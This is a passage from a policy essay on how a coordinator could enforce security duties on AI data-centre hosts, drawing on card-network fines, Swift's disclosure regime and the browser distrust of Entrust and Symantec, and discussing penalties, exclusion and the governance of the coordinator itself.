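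The bond could be a letter of credit. If a bank charged 2 percent a year, an $80 million letter would cost the host $1.6 million a year. The bank would pay when it received the right documents, and the host could argue about the breach afterwards.

Heavy penalties can discourage hosts from reporting their own breaches. If the penalty is $80 million and the chance of detection is 25 percent, hiding a breach costs a host $20 million on average, so the penalty for a reported breach has to be clearly lower than that. This reduced penalty should cover only mistakes, because otherwise a host could cut its staff on purpose, keep the savings, then report the breach and pay the lower penalty.

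Most of this arithmetic is irrelevant to a host that has misunderstood a rule or doesn't know its software is out of date. A cure order is more useful in such cases. It should state what the host must fix, by when, and how the coordinator will test the repair. All three compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues designed for AI developers include corrective action plans alongside harsher sanctions.

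### Will a court enforce an $80 million penalty?

Common-law courts let companies agree in advance how much one will pay the other after a breach, but they generally won't enforce a sum meant as punishment. New York's highest court explained the distinction in a 1977 case about a lease of milk trucks, *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd*. The amount must be reasonably proportionate to the probable loss, and the actual loss must be hard to estimate. The court upheld a clause that made the customer pay half the remaining rent.

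A coordinator would struggle to pass this test because its own loss from a breach is close to zero. Even if the court counted the customers' losses, the penalty could still be too large. In the example, it is four times the host's saving only because three breaches in four go unnoticed. If the missing security staff caused a probable loss of $30 million, a New York court could well treat the $80 million penalty as a punishment.

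English law is more helpful. Since 2015 the UK Supreme Court has asked whether a payment is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In one of the two cases that established this test, Barry Beavis overstayed a two-hour limit in a shopping centre car park by almost an hour, and ParkingEye, the company that managed the car park, charged him £85. The overstay cost ParkingEye no money, but the court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers.

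A coordinator also manages something that other people depend on, so it could make a similar argument. $80 million is far more than £85, but the court also said that it would hesitate to interfere with terms negotiated by well-advised companies with similar bargaining power. The coordinator might therefore choose English law and explain in the contract why undetected breaches justify a high figure. It might also scale the amount to the seriousness of the breach, because a flat $80 million for both a late report and a missing security team would be much easier to challenge.

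Hosts could also pay a large annual fee and get most of it back if they passed their audits. Courts tend to enforce the loss of a discount more readily than a fine, although they may consider how the term works rather than what the contract calls it.

### Fines in the card industry

Three private schemes have enforced security rules on many companies. The card networks rely mainly on fines, the banking network Swift on disclosure, and browser makers on exclusion.

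The card networks can collect quickly because they fine a shop through its bank. After a computer break-in at Genesco, an American shoe retailer, Visa collected about $13 million this way. Genesco sued in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties, but the companies settled.

The networks can also expel a company, but they are more lenient with some companies than others. In 2005 Visa announced that it would cut off CardSystems, a payment processor, after a break-in exposed about 40 million card accounts. CardSystems sold its business within months. Heartland, one of the largest American processors, suffered an even bigger theft. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009 but let it keep processing payments on probation, and restored it to the list within about two months. Heartland may have handled its incident better, but many shops also depended on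 it.

The scheme has had mixed results. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 28 percent of the organisations it studied were fully compliant when assessors checked them partway through the yearly cycle, down from 55 percent three years earlier. Verizon sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in reporting low compliance. Still, the figures suggest that many companies prepare for the yearly assessment and then let their standards slip, which is a good reason for unannounced audits.

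### Disclosure at Swift

Swift is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between about 12,000 financial institutions. In 2016 thieves sent false instructions through the Swift connection of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million. Swift's own network was working normally, but the bank had weak security.

Swift responded with a set of mandatory controls for its customers. According to Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, each customer must declare every year whether it complies and have an independent assessment to support the declaration. If it doesn't, Swift can report the failure to the customer's financial supervisor. The Payments Association's *Staying apace with Swift's Customer Security Programme* adds that other institutions dealing with the customer can see that it doesn't comply. Swift can also send outside assessors for a surprise inspection, which Swift pays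 for.

Swift reported that 89 percent of customers had made their declarations by the first deadline, at the end of 2017, and that those customers sent over 99 percent of the messages on its main service. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) states that since the start of 2021 no customer had reported a fraudulent message being sent over the network.

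That is an impressive record, though it came from Swift and covers only incidents that customers reported. Banks also had their own reasons to improve their security after the Bangladesh theft. Supervisors used the declarations less than the central banks overseeing Swift had hoped, partly because some countries have several supervisors. Scrutiny from other banks may therefore have produced much of the improvement.

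A coordinator could copy this cheaply by showing developers which controls each host has failed, without publishing details that would help an attacker. A bank can demand extra checks from a non-compliant partner, but disclosure would have less effect on AI hosts while developers are short of computing power, because a developer may have no other host to use.

### Entrust and the browsers

When someone opens bakery.web, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document that confirms the site really is bakery.web. Companies called certificate authorities issue these documents, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. If a browser maker stops trusting an authority, people using that browser see a full-page warning when they visit sites that use the authority's certificates.

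Entrust, a certificate authority, misread an industry rule and issued thousands of certificates with missing information. The rules required it to cancel them within five days. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, found that Entrust had cancelled only 55 percent of one group of 26,668 certificates by 1 May 2024.

The original mistakes were fairly minor, but Mozilla (2024) objected to how Entrust handled them, including its decision to keep issuing faulty certificates. Entrust had promised to improve after similar incidents in 2020. Mozilla gave it until 7 June to explain what had gone wrong and propose a plan with a timetable and measurable goals.

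Entrust met the deadline but didn't satisfy its critics. It marked one action in its plan, setting up a "change control board", as complete. A commenter on Mozilla's public mailing list pointed out that the plan didn't explain what the board would decide or how anyone could tell whether it worked. Others complained that Entrust charged extra for automation, which would have helped customers replace faulty certificates quickly.

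On 27 June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. The ban covered only certificates issued after 11 November, so existing ones kept working until they expired. Websites had more than four months to find another supplier, and businesses could override the ban on their own computers.

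Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) described the company's later errors as "non-security related". That may be true of each error, but a certificate authority that can't replace harmless faulty certificates in five days may also be too slow when someone steals a key, so Google was right to judge Entrust's response as well as its original mistake.

Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, in January 2025 (Entrust 2025). By September, Sectigo had moved over half a million certificates to its own system (Sectigo 2025). The sanction ended Entrust's role in this market without suddenly taking its customers' websites offline.

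### A host too big to expel

Excluding a larger authority took much longer. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) argued that some certificate authorities had become "too big to be revoked". Cancelling Comodo's main certificate, for example, would have stopped people from connecting securely to a significant part of the internet.

A year later Google faced this problem with Symantec, which had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Google's investigation began with 127 suspect certificates and grew to cover at least 30,000. In early 2015 Symantec had accounted for more than 30 percent of all valid certificates, so in March 2017 Google proposed to withdraw trust in stages. It warned that if it excluded Symantec suddenly, people would see so many error messages that they would learn to ignore them.

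Some website owners were still furious. One accused Google of "screwing over 30,000+ innocent bystanders", and another replied that they should blame Symantec. Google later accepted a slower timetable to limit the disruption. According to Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018), the last stage reached ordinary users in October 2018, 19 months after the first proposal. Tom's Hardware's *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates* reports that Symantec had by then sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert.

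Symantec's size delayed its exclusion but didn't prevent it. An AI host would be harder to exclude, because a website can get a new certificate from another authority far more easily than a developer can find thousands of GPUs elsewhere.

Suppose one host carries 40 percent of a model's traffic and the others normally run at 80 percent of capacity. If the coordinator forced the developer to leave that host, the others could handle only 75 percent of the traffic (60 ÷ 0.8), so a quarter of requests would fail. The host knows this, so it can safely ignore the threat. With the same spare capacity, the developer could drop a host without losing requests only if that host carried 20 percent of the traffic or less.

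The coordinator could make its threat more credible by persuading developers to spread their traffic or reserve more capacity. It could also use smaller sanctions, such as excluding one badly run data centre while the host's other sites keep working.

A ban on new business is probably the best sanction for a large host. If a host signs $5 billion of new contracts a year and expects a 10 percent profit on them, a three-month ban could cost it $125 million, which is more than the $80 million needed in the earlier example. Existing users would also keep their service. The ban would cost a host much less if it had no machines left to sell. Anthropic's commitments to its largest hosts also run into the 2030s, so a ban on new contracts could take years to reduce a host's share of the work.

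A ban would also reduce the supply of computing power and help the banned host's competitors. They shouldn't have a vote on it.

### Do contracts hold only the willing?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a contract with an AI developer "binds least when it matters most". If a supervisor ordered a developer to stop a project worth years of work, the developer could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself or move the work to another country. They conclude that lasting control of the most powerful AI will need laws, with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the kind of oversight they propose.

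A host could also avoid its duties by putting its new data centres in a subsidiary that never signed, or by selling an old one to a company that owes the coordinator nothing. The contract can make this harder by covering affiliates, requiring any buyer of a site to take on the same duties, and keeping the bond in place during a long notice period. A host also can't move a data centre abroad as easily as a developer can move its research. But none of this helps with a host that refuses to sign.

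The paper answers its own objection by arguing that a contract can build expertise and expectations while lawmakers write the law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread about them. It published its findings and could expel those that failed. Government supervision later took over this role.

Swift is a more recent example. Central banks have overseen it since the late 1990s. They relied on persuasion and had no legal power to enforce their standards, according to *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, a Belgian parliamentary report (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025). In April 2025, Belgium passed a law to give them that power. The law keeps the existing cooperation between central banks and adds enforceable duties, according to *The 2025 Financial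 and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Versluys, 2025). It was due to take effect in early 2026.

These cases support the reply, because lawmakers could build on years of practical experience. But the informal arrangement for Swift lasted more than 25 years, far too long to wait for AI. A voluntary scheme can also delay a law by making the problem look solved. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect investors to mistakenly believe it is solved even if developers only publish answers to some questions about who controls them.

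A coordinator could reduce that risk by publishing which large hosts haven't signed and which duties it has been unable to enforce. Legislators would then know where a law is most needed.

Signing first also puts a host at a disadvantage if its competitors don't follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the most costly duties take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as with many treaties. This makes sense for duties such as reserving spare machines. Incident reporting should start with the first signature, since it is cheap and useful even from one host. Making one host's duties depend on its rivals' signatures would need an antitrust review.

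### Who checks the coordinator?

Google judged Symantec and Entrust while running its own certificate authority. Its decisions look justified on the evidence, but its announcement about Entrust didn't mention any appeal to someone outside Google. A coordinator that could cost a host $125 million would need stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as an independent appeal.

Appeals should be decided quickly enough to make a difference. In an emergency, the coordinator might act first and defend its decision to an independent panel within days. A fine or a ban on new business could usually wait until the panel had ruled. If the panel found that the coordinator had broken its own rules, the coordinator should have to reconsider within a fixed time. This would avoid the main weakness of ICANN's reviews. The coordinator should also compensate any host it had wrongly banned.

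Relying on a host's money can compromise a coordinator. If the coordinator costs $50 million a year to run and one host pays $20 million, that host can threaten to stop paying. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund for supervisors of AI developers, run by an independent body, so that no company pays the people who check it. Fixing hosts' contributions several years ahead and keeping a year's costs in reserve would also help.

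A coordinator that kept its fines would also be tempted to find breaches, because an $80 million penalty would be more than its yearly budget. The money should go to the affected customers or to a fund for keeping services running.

Most people who understand AI data centres well enough to inspect them have worked for hosts or developers, and many will want to do so again. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before a supervisor can join a company it has supervised. Mengesha would give the technical decisions in the emergency-planning scheme to an independent panel with rotating members. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of qualified people, so the coordinator would have to pay well.

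Swift's customers own it, and each country's use of the network determines how many board seats that country can have. This gives the board a good understanding of the business, but in a hosting coordinator the same arrangement would give the largest hosts the most control over their own inspections. Even at Swift, the new Belgian law adds rules on independent board members, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing.

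A coordinator can also fail by doing too little. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that a supervisor record its decisions not to act, and that someone else review them. For AI hosting, customers such as the airline should be able to request that review, because a host has no reason to appeal when the coordinator leaves it alone.
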